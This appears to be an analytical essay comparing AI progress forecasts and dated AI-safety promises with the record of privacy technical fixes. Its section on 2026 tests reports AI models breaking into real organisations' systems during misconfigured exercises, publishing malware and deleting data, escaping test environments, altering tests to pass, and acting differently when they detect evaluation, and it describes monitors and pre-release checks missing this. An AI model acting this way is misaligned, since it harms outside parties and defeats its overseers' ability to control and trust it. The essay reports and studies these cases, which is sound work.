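Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Some of the largest misses were:

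| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
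| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only a little. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. "A little" is generous, since a six-month plan that takes 18 months has overrun by 200 per cent. Still, the leaders were right about the direction and approximate speed of progress when most other people were not.

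These misses are not as independent as they look, because all the forecasts depended on how fast AI in general would improve. When progress sped up, nearly everyone was wrong at the same time. Some people, however, overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts were advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July they revised that to about 75 per cent.

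AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that follows the loudest public predictions, gives a less flattering score. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. These two misses required employers to reorganise their work, whereas the successful prediction only required a model to solve problems. Five predictions chosen for their loudness are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd likewise notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

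### Why the errors point in opposite directions

One explanation is who makes the prediction. In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when someone from the fourth study would finish the computer assignment. The people doing the work had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5, and were far more likely to mention the person's past record and possible obstacles. AI forecasts differ in a similar way, with company leaders predicting dates that are slightly too early and outsiders predicting dates that are too late. Outsiders who rely on past trends do badly when the pace changes. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

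Todd also blames people's tendency to expect linear growth when growth is exponential. If a model's test score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year and keeps doubling annually, it will reach 32 per cent after three more years. Someone who expected it to gain two points a year would predict 10 per cent.

The number of people who have to succeed may matter more. Only one company has to pass a test of AI ability. If five companies each have an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. A fix for a social problem often needs everyone's cooperation. If five parties are each 80 per cent likely to agree, independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Neither calculation is exact, because companies copy one another and opponents form alliances. Kahneman and Tversky observed that people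 underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. This mistake makes a plan look too safe when those things are obstacles, and a breakthrough look too distant when they are separate attempts to achieve it.

Financial incentives have the same effect. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) distinguishes project managers who want accurate estimates from those who see optimistic ones as a way to get a project started. Better forecasting methods help the first group but are of little use to the second. Similarly, a company that promises to remove a harm may benefit from calming regulators or customers, then lose income if it keeps the promise. An AI company that promises a more capable model, by contrast, expects to earn money by delivering it and can attract more investment to speed up the work.

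The available records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because outsiders made most of the AI forecasts, while the companies and agencies responsible made all the promises of technical fixes. Comparing one company's deadlines for new abilities with its deadlines for safety measures would at least ensure that both came from the same source.

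## Dated promises about AI safety

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has set deadlines for both safety research and new AI abilities. In July 2023 it set a four-year deadline for working out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. In October 2025 it gave itself eleven months to build an AI "research intern", and it reports that it succeeded. The second task was much smaller, and the four years are not over, so we can't tell from this comparison whether new abilities arrive closer to schedule than safety measures.

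AI companies and their leaders have given few other dates for solving a safety problem. Some of their statements are forecasts of what will happen, whoever brings it about. Others are goals that the speaker intends to pursue but may not reach. A few are commitments of resources, such as staff or computing power. A company may miss a research goal because the problem is hard, but if it withholds computing power it already has, the reason is more likely to be its priorities.

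### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Developers at the time trained models to give answers that people rated highly. People can't reliably rate work they don't understand, so OpenAI expected this method to fail for systems much smarter than the raters.

It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then have many copies of it solve the rest of the problem. To make sure this automated researcher was trustworthy, a new team would use other AI systems to help people evaluate its work, and would search its behaviour and inner workings for problems. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests caught them.

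Jan Leike led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said he wanted to automate at least 99 per cent of the team's tasks. If people do only the remaining 1 per cent, the same staff can support about 100 times as much research. With 90 per cent automated, they could support only ten times as much, so most of the benefit comes from automating the last and hardest tasks.

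Leike also set intermediate dates. By mid-2025 the team would know which techniques could make the automated researcher trustworthy, leaving mostly engineering work. By mid-2026 it would nearly finish building the researcher, leaving a year to align superintelligence. He allowed for delay if AI progress was slow, because the problem would then be less urgent. Progress has been fast, so that exception doesn't apply.

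Unlike most such statements, OpenAI's announcement included a criterion for success. According to a footnote, a solution had to include evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community". This standard is demanding because OpenAI cannot declare success by itself, though it is unclear how many researchers would have to agree. Leike added that if the team failed, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

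The deadline for this goal is July 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledged that the company did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop better successors without human researchers. A company that had solved superintelligence alignment would presumably know how. Failure therefore looks likely, but seven months remain, and AI researchers were wrong by decades about when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics.

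### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI also promised to give the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Ten months later Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other jobs. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024) reported in *Fortune* that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to the promised share and managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

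One of them said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. Its pledge would then be 20 units over four years. At an even 5 units a year, the team should have received about 4 by the time it closed. But OpenAI could also have planned to supply 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the total at the end. The pledge also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grows. If it later had 1,000 units, 20 of them would be only 2 per cent.

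OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could still claim to have kept the pledge by counting alignment work elsewhere in the company. Outsiders could not check that claim without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and what it counted as alignment work. The pledge is formally pending, but OpenAI broke it as far as the original team was concerned.

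After the team closed, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman said the company would focus on testing the models it was developing, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. This differs from the programme OpenAI had announced, though it may be a sensible way to do safety research.

### The research intern

*Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman set two more dates in an October 2025 livestream, September 2026 for an "intern-level research assistant" and 2028 for a full AI researcher. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

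OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that the agents' success rate had generally risen since January. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since human interns need supervision too. The promise counts as kept, although OpenAI both set the standard and measured the result.

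But this was a promise of a new ability, which would help safety only if OpenAI used it for safety research. The company says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but its figures do not separate alignment from other work. Leike had argued in 2023 that automation would help alignment more than the rest of AI research, because alignment had fewer people. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on making AI more capable, a ratio of one to ten. If each group gains 1,000 AI workers, the totals become 1,100 and 2,000, and alignment has more than half as many workers as the other group. If each person gains ten AI workers, the totals become 1,100 and 11,000, and the ratio is still one to ten. Each researcher at OpenAI seems to run their own agents, which is closer to the second case.

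The new dates also fit badly with the old ones. The 2023 plan required an automated alignment researcher by mid-2026. OpenAI now expects its automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the deadline for solving the whole problem. The delay may be smaller than it looks, because the two systems differ. According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system should be able to set its own research questions, whereas Leike thought a system could be very useful if people gave it small, well-defined tasks and pieced the results together. The research intern already does some such tasks.

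### Forecasts about false statements

A language model "hallucinates" when it states something false as if it were true, such as a court case that never happened. Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* recounts that Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this. Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

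Others expected an even faster solution. Marcus told The Jakarta Post (2025) that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had offered in 2023 to bet him any amount that hallucinations would disappear within three months. This is Marcus's memory of a conversation with an opponent, so it deserves less weight than a published statement. A former Google researcher made a more cautious claim in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). That forecast is almost impossible to disprove, because a problem can remain unsolved and still be called "solvable". O'Brien (2023) had already reported for the Associated Press that some experts doubted a solution existed.

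Crovitz, who runs a company that rates news sources, thought developers had every incentive to succeed. Social networks can earn money from false stories that attract attention, he argued, but AI companies sell their models to businesses and governments that insist on reliable information. If he is right, the market should help to solve this safety problem.

To judge Suleyman's forecast, someone has to decide what to measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts in areas such as law, health and software, and allows them to decline to answer. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company calculates a "hallucination rate" as

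wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions the model declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it either answers wrongly or declines. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 4 has a rate of 60 per cent, although only 6 per cent of its responses are false. A model that answers 10 correctly and declines the other 90 has a rate of zero, but it is hardly any use. One of the lowest rates in the actual test, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards.

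In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4 per cent. The next table compares Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, the test's top scorer, with two models from around Suleyman's deadline. The scores for those two models come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The last column is calculated from the other two, except for Claude Fable 5.2, where the calculation starts from Artificial Analysis's net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones).

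| Model | Period | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Around the end of 2025 | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Around the end of 2025 | 43% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 79% | About 57% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | At most 79% | 4% | At most 4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have almost the same hallucination rate, but the newer model gives about a third as many wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly. The improvement is probably larger than the table shows, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

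Suleyman's forecast had failed on this test by the end of 2025, the latest date that "by 2025" could mean. The two models from that period were wrong on a third or more of all questions, well above even the 20 per cent that Marcus says Suleyman would have allowed. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. But people ask chatbots many easier questions, and a chatbot that can search the web doesn't have to rely on memory. Some models may well have been right more than 80 per cent of the time on ordinary questions, so the verdict is "No?".

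A year later, Gemini 4 Argon would pass whether the limit were 20 per cent of all questions or 20 per cent of the questions the model could not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 would pass only under the first limit. GPT-6 Astra would fail under the second, and would pass under the first only if it answered at least 61 per cent of the questions correctly. Developers can therefore reduce guessing, but not all of them have done so.

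OpenAI has made progress too. Artificial Analysis found that the rate was 92 per cent for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, and that accuracy rose slightly as the rate fell, so the reduction did not come merely from the model refusing more questions it could have answered.

### Reading a model's inner workings

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set a goal for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares the ideal tool to a medical scanner that could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power before it caused harm.

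The difficulty is that a single artificial neuron usually helps to represent many unrelated ideas. Anthropic's researchers use a mathematical technique to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to one idea. They can then trace how features affect one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin. The researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. On that estimate, they had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's features.

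The goal is pending, and the most generous deadline is the end of 2027. Even then it will be hard to judge, because showing that a tool detects "most" problems requires knowing how many there are, including those the tool misses. Researchers can plant problems so that they know the number. Amodei describes an exercise in which one group trained a model to exploit a loophole and several others tried to discover what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. Finding 70 of 100 planted problems would give a detection rate of 70% for planted problems, but problems that arise by accident may be harder to find.

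In the same essay, Amodei bet "strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. This forecast is later than his 2027 goal, which suggests that he did not think meeting the goal was the most likely outcome. The later dates are therefore the better ones to use when planning around his statements. He also worried that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability tools were ready.

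### What happened in the 2026 tests

Anthropic has since published a detailed account of problems that its tools and tests missed. In July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September it added a fourth case and analysed the first three in depth. Each began as an exercise in which a model had to break into an invented target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside contractor had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open.

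In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model, which Anthropic uses only internally, stopped once it identified the systems as real. That may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran the episode from earlier points.

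In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the exercise.

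The case is a hard test of Amodei's goal. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Interpretability helped only afterward, when it "weakly suggested" that some of what Mythos 5 wrote did not match its internal state. A monitoring system that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake.

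Other evidence from the same assessment is more encouraging. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by attacking a system outside it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, and new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

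A fall from 80 to 30 per cent is a large improvement but far from a solution. A model with an independent 30 per cent chance of causing harm in each of ten such situations would have a 97 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. The true risk is hard to estimate and could be lower or higher. Such situations should be rare in ordinary use, and the newer models attacked only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But a model that behaves well in a simulation might behave differently outside it.

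The contractor's mistake doesn't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September Fortune reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed it.

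OpenAI kept an undated promise when it responded to the July incident. It had said it would slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable risk, and for two weeks it paused one form of training on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on Astra again, this time because of the model's hacking abilities. The computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but about 85 per cent of that reduction was computing power that OpenAI's researchers moved to other models, so the restriction mainly changed what they worked on.

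Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have solved alignment. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as apparently the best-aligned it had released, but warned that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model of that name as the best-aligned in the world. A company can truthfully make such a comparison every few months without saying how much misbehaviour would be acceptable.

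### The promises in one table

The table uses the same three tests as the count of technical fixes, and a question mark again means a reasonable person could disagree.

| Statement | Kind | Made | Due | On time? | Worked? | Lasted? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve superintelligence alignment | Goal | July 2023 | July 2027 | Pending | Pending | Pending | OpenAI |
| A fifth of computing power for that work | Commitment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Pending; not to the original team | Unclear | Team closed after ten months | OpenAI; Kahn |
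| Hallucinations gone | Forecast | 2023 | Three months later | No | — | — | The Jakarta Post |
| Hallucinations largely eliminated | Forecast | June 2023 | End of 2025 | No? | — | — | Crovitz; Artificial Analysis |
| Hallucinations "solvable" | Forecast | April 2024 | April 2025 | Unclear | — | — | Fortune |
| Interpretability detects most problems | Goal | April 2025 | End of 2027 | Pending | Pending | Pending | Amodei |
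| AI research intern | Goal (ability) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Yes | Yes? | Too early | Harvey; OpenAI |
| Automated AI researcher | Goal (ability) | October 2025 | March 2028 | Pending | Pending | Pending | Harvey; OpenAI |

Only two of the five statements about solving a safety problem came with a standard for success. OpenAI put its standard in a footnote, and Suleyman's is known only through Marcus, who wanted to bet against him. The other three used words such as "reliably" and "solvable" without saying how to test them. Leike's greatest worry was that developers would not know how well aligned their systems were, and that reasonable experts would disagree about this while a company lost money every week it delayed a release.

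Three of the eight statements can count as dated promises in the strict sense, which requires a named fix and a responsible party with some control over the outcome. Two of the three are pending and one was probably broken. Suleyman's forecast can count because, like Bill Gates when he made his forecast about spam, he ran a company that was working on the problem. Hoffman and the former Google researcher were predicting what the whole industry would do. The promised computing power is a means to a fix, and the two promised automated researchers are new abilities rather than fixes.

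With no successes in one case, the formula used for the technical fixes gives an estimated success rate of 33 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 78 per cent. Counting the research intern as a success raises the estimate to 50 per cent, with an interval from 14 to 86. Both estimates are very uncertain. The first will fall to 20 per cent if both goals due in 2027 are missed, and rise to 60 per cent if both are met.

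## Whether the privacy record is a fair guide to alignment

Only one dated promise about AI safety has come due, so a base rate for alignment has to come from promises in other fields. Based on the count of promised technical fixes, most of them about privacy, the estimated chance of on-time delivery is about 24 per cent. That record is a reasonable guide to whether companies will adopt alignment methods that put them at some disadvantage, but a weaker guide to whether researchers will find methods that work.

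### When technical fixes work

Weinberg thought a technical fix succeeds by reducing the number of decisions that people have to make differently. One of his examples was birth control. The pill requires a woman to keep up her resolve every day, whereas she has to accept an intra-uterine device only once. Changing how an AI model is trained requires even less of the public, because one developer makes the change and every user of the model gets it. In that respect, alignment suits a technical fix better than most social problems do.

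Weinberg expected engineers to succeed easily only "once one understands the scientific principles" behind a device. Nobody understands how training shapes a model well enough to predict what it will do in every new situation. Weinberg also conceded that technology would never replace social engineering, by which he meant laws, education and other ways of changing behaviour. He thought technology might help most by giving people more time. An alignment method that worked for two years would do that, but people would still have to use the time.

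Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson later tried to identify which problems suit a technical fix. Their 2008 *Nature* article, summarised in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, compares vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both, but only vaccination has made great progress. Sarewitz and Nelson concluded that a fix is likely to work if the technology itself provides most of the causal link between problem and solution, if people can agree on whether it has succeeded, and if researchers are improving an existing standard technical core.

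A vaccine meets the condition about cause and effect because it protects a child even in a badly run health system. Privacy tools often don't meet it. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. They used private set intersection, a kind of encryption that lets two companies find the records they have in common without showing each other the rest. If Maya saw an advertisement for boots and later bought a pair by card, the companies could count the advertisement as a success. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) argue in *You Still See Me* that even if such tools do everything their designers intend, they can extend surveillance by letting companies combine data they had kept apart. Maya may object to the tracking itself, which the encryption does not prevent.

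Alignment training has a similar gap, because a model can earn high ratings without doing what its users intend, for example by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass.

*The Vaccine Exception*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, contrasts vaccines with face masks to show what clear criteria for success look like. Researchers can see whether vaccinated people are protected, but the benefit of a mask depends on its material, how people wear it and how close together they stand. Differential privacy looks more like a vaccine in theory, because its guarantee is a formula. Even so, the Census Bureau and its critics argued for years about whether an attack on the 2010 data had succeeded. Alignment researchers have clear measures for some faults, such as the share of factual questions a model gets wrong, but not for whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, since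 a safe model would get the same score.

People developed the first vaccine by trial and error more than two centuries ago, before there was a theory to explain it, and researchers have been improving on it ever since. A working method like this is a technical core. Adding noise to a statistic is another, and engineers have used it for both census tables and phone keyboards. Google had to invent one for advertising without tracking while the deadline approached. Alignment has a core for present models in training on ratings. But OpenAI expected that method to fail for systems much smarter than the raters, so its promise about superintelligence depended on a core that nobody had built.

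By these rules, alignment is a poor candidate for a quick fix. Sarewitz advised policymakers to treat research that fails the rules as fundamental work that can succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing. That advice is hard to reconcile with a four-year deadline.

The rules can be wrong, though. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz point out in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without an established theory or a standard core. They conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress, and use them to screen out unpromising routes. In their formal version, experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule makes the total zero. Multiplying the scores is one formula that meets their conditions. With this formula, a technology with scores of 0.9,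 0.9 and 0.2 would get 0.16, so one serious weakness would outweigh two strengths. Volta's battery would have scored close to zero, so a low score is better treated as a warning than as a forecast of failure.

### Incentives that privacy and alignment share

A company that adopts a privacy fix usually pays for it, while other people get much of the benefit. The same is often true of alignment. A developer that spends three more months testing a model loses three months of sales. If the tests stop the model from breaking into a stranger's database, the stranger benefits and may never know. OpenAI's original alignment team reportedly never got close to the computing power the company had pledged.

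Both fields also involve disputes about values. Suppose the boot shop installs an AI assistant. The shop wants to sell its most profitable boots, and Maya wants the cheapest pair that will last. Engineers can make the assistant follow either of them more reliably, but no experiment can settle whose wishes should come first. Barbereau and van Gend object in *'Must Fix Trust'* that privacy tools can give the companies that build them more power over such choices. They think Apple and Google, for example, took over decisions about contact tracing during the pandemic that belonged to public institutions. Exposure notification has the best record of any fix in the count, so even a fix that ships, works and lasts can leave this kind of dispute unresolved.

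A promised fix can also help a company before it works, by giving regulators a reason to wait. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe privacy tools and alignment techniques as two versions of this strategy. They argue that companies use privacy tools to place their activities outside existing laws. In its 2021 comments on a draft of the European Union's AI law, for example, Google argued that tools such as federated learning would keep it from handling some datasets directly, so it could not show that those datasets met the draft's requirements or give regulators direct access to them.

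Companies can use safety research to influence future laws. Yew and Judge describe an awkward argument that tests of AI systems are rigorous enough for companies to regulate themselves with, but that the science is too young to write into law. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of a Californian bill that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Alignment techniques can also reassure officials. In Constitutional AI, one AI system checks another's answers against written principles. Yew and Judge cite documents from the European Parliament's archives unit stating that this method "ensures" the AI follows the rules.

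Yew and Judge do not argue that any of these techniques fail, and a company may sincerely believe that an early law would be bad. Their examples are also hand-picked, so they show a motive but not how often it matters. But if a promise calms regulators as soon as a company makes it, the company has less reason to keep it.

### What developers can do alone

Google could not remove third-party cookies from Chrome without threatening other companies' income. A developer that wants its model to stop altering tests doesn't have that problem, and it can retrain the model and release it to every customer on the same day. Customers will pay for the improvement because businesses that buy an AI programmer want code that works. The developer can also act without its rivals, whereas Do Not Track was useless unless advertisers agreed to honour it.

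AI can also do some of the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, including training models to withstand hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. This separated research judgement from programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and used their best attempt at each problem as the standard.

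A model's multiplier is the amount of computing an expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed roughly 17 hours of computing to match an expert's 40. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

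This is good evidence that AI can speed up research when experiments are the bottleneck. But the models' final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The models also produced no new ideas by the study's standard. An AI system classified 540 of their submissions and found none with a component missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions contained no new ideas either, so the problems may have left little room for invention.

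Some of the models' weaknesses matter more for alignment. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this. A safety team with the same habit could mistake a chance result for an improvement in safety. However, an audit found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading current models, although Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to their own careful prompts and task design.

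Alignment researchers often have no score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version of this problem by telling two models, on four of the tasks, that a score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the human experts had been able to see their scores.

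If the multiplier doubles every three months whether or not the models can see a score, the lack of a score would be a small obstacle, because halving the multiplier puts AI only three months behind. But Jaffe and Sherburn had a correct score even when they hid it from the models, and nobody has one for how a model will behave when it believes no one is checking.

Choosing what to study may also be harder for AI than choosing how to study it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. In AI safety, even people disagree about which proposals are good. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences within each of 92 pairs of proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those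 preferences 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Failures that customers do not see

Customers will pay to remove the faults they notice. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can complain or switch to a competitor. But if the agent breaks into another firm's system to finish its task, the customer may see only that the task is done. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to fix some alignment problems but little incentive to fix others, including misbehaviour that nobody is checking for.

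Control over a model is also less useful when rivals are close behind. If the recent trend in TasteVal continued, a developer that held back a finished model for three months would release it when the best rival models were twice as good at choosing experiments. Two developers might both prefer that everyone wait, but still release early because neither trusts the other to wait. A developer can adopt a safety method on its own, but doing so cannot protect the public from the models of a developer that refuses to adopt it.

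A law could change these incentives, as California's did when it required companies to respect a browser's opt-out signal. AI developers would then have to deal with hidden faults even if customers did not ask. Lawmakers would still need a way to check compliance, which is harder for a model's behaviour than for a browser signal.

The privacy record therefore probably understates how often companies will fix alignment faults that paying customers notice. For hidden faults that harm outsiders, it is a reasonable guide to whether companies will adopt a remedy, but it may overstate the chance that one will exist. The Census Bureau had a mathematically proven method before it promised to use it in the 2020 census, whereas alignment researchers have nothing equivalent for systems much smarter than people.

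### Choosing a reference class

An estimated probability can change with the reference class, as it did for the hospital's new records system. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency, with which philosophers usually associate it. A forecaster who treats probability as a degree of belief therefore can't avoid the problem by calling her estimate a personal judgement.

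Amodei's goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027 is a good example. It belongs to at least five classes, and the formula from the count of technical fixes gives these estimates of its chance of arriving on time:

| Reference class | Kept on time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All technical fixes that have fallen due | 4 of 19 | 24% |
| Fixes known to have been promised at least 18 months ahead | 0 of 6 | 13% |
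| Changes to a company's own product that no other business had to adopt | 2 of 7 | 33% |
| AI developers' dated safety promises | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| The same, plus OpenAI's research intern | 1 of 2 | 50% |

The seven changes to a company's own product are the two for Gboard, Chrome's IP Protection, Apple's photo scanning and Messages warnings, and encryption on Messenger and Instagram. Someone else might put different cases in this class. The classes closest to AI are also the smallest, so a forecaster has to choose between relevance and sample size.

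*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A forecaster with two or three alignment promises has too few predictions to benefit, unlike an insurer with a million customers.

The phrase "outside view" can obscure the choice of reference class. People now use it for counts of similar cases, but also for trend lines, expert surveys and even the feeling that a prediction sounds too strange. The evidence for counting similar cases comes mostly from predictions about familiar tasks, such as when a student will finish an assignment, and does not automatically support the other methods.

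A stricter test is whether the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. If it does, the comparison is an analogy and deserves less weight. The technical fixes already range from a census to a phone keyboard, and alignment's incentives would fit among them. Its engineering would not because, unlike a cookie, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated.

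### A worked forecast

The forecast below applies the three tests to Amodei's interpretability goal, using illustrative inputs. The goal counts as shipped if, by the end of 2027, Anthropic routinely uses a tool that it says detects most model problems. The tool works if independent researchers confirm this, and lasts if it still detects most problems in new models three years later.

The starting estimate of 24 per cent, or 5 chances in 21, is equivalent to odds of 5 to 16, or 0.31. For each piece of evidence, a forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the promise succeeds divided by the probability of seeing it if the promise fails. The odds rise if the ratio is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

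Amodei set the goal about 32 months before the deadline. None of the four kept promises in the count had a known lead time of 18 months or more, but six of the 15 broken ones did. Adding an imaginary case of each kind, as before, gives shares of 1 in 6 and 7 in 17, and a ratio of 0.4. Anthropic also controls its own models. Two of the four kept promises and five of the 15 broken ones were changes to a company's own product, which gives a ratio of 1.4 by the same method. The ratio for faster research with AI is a guess, here 1.5. The new odds are

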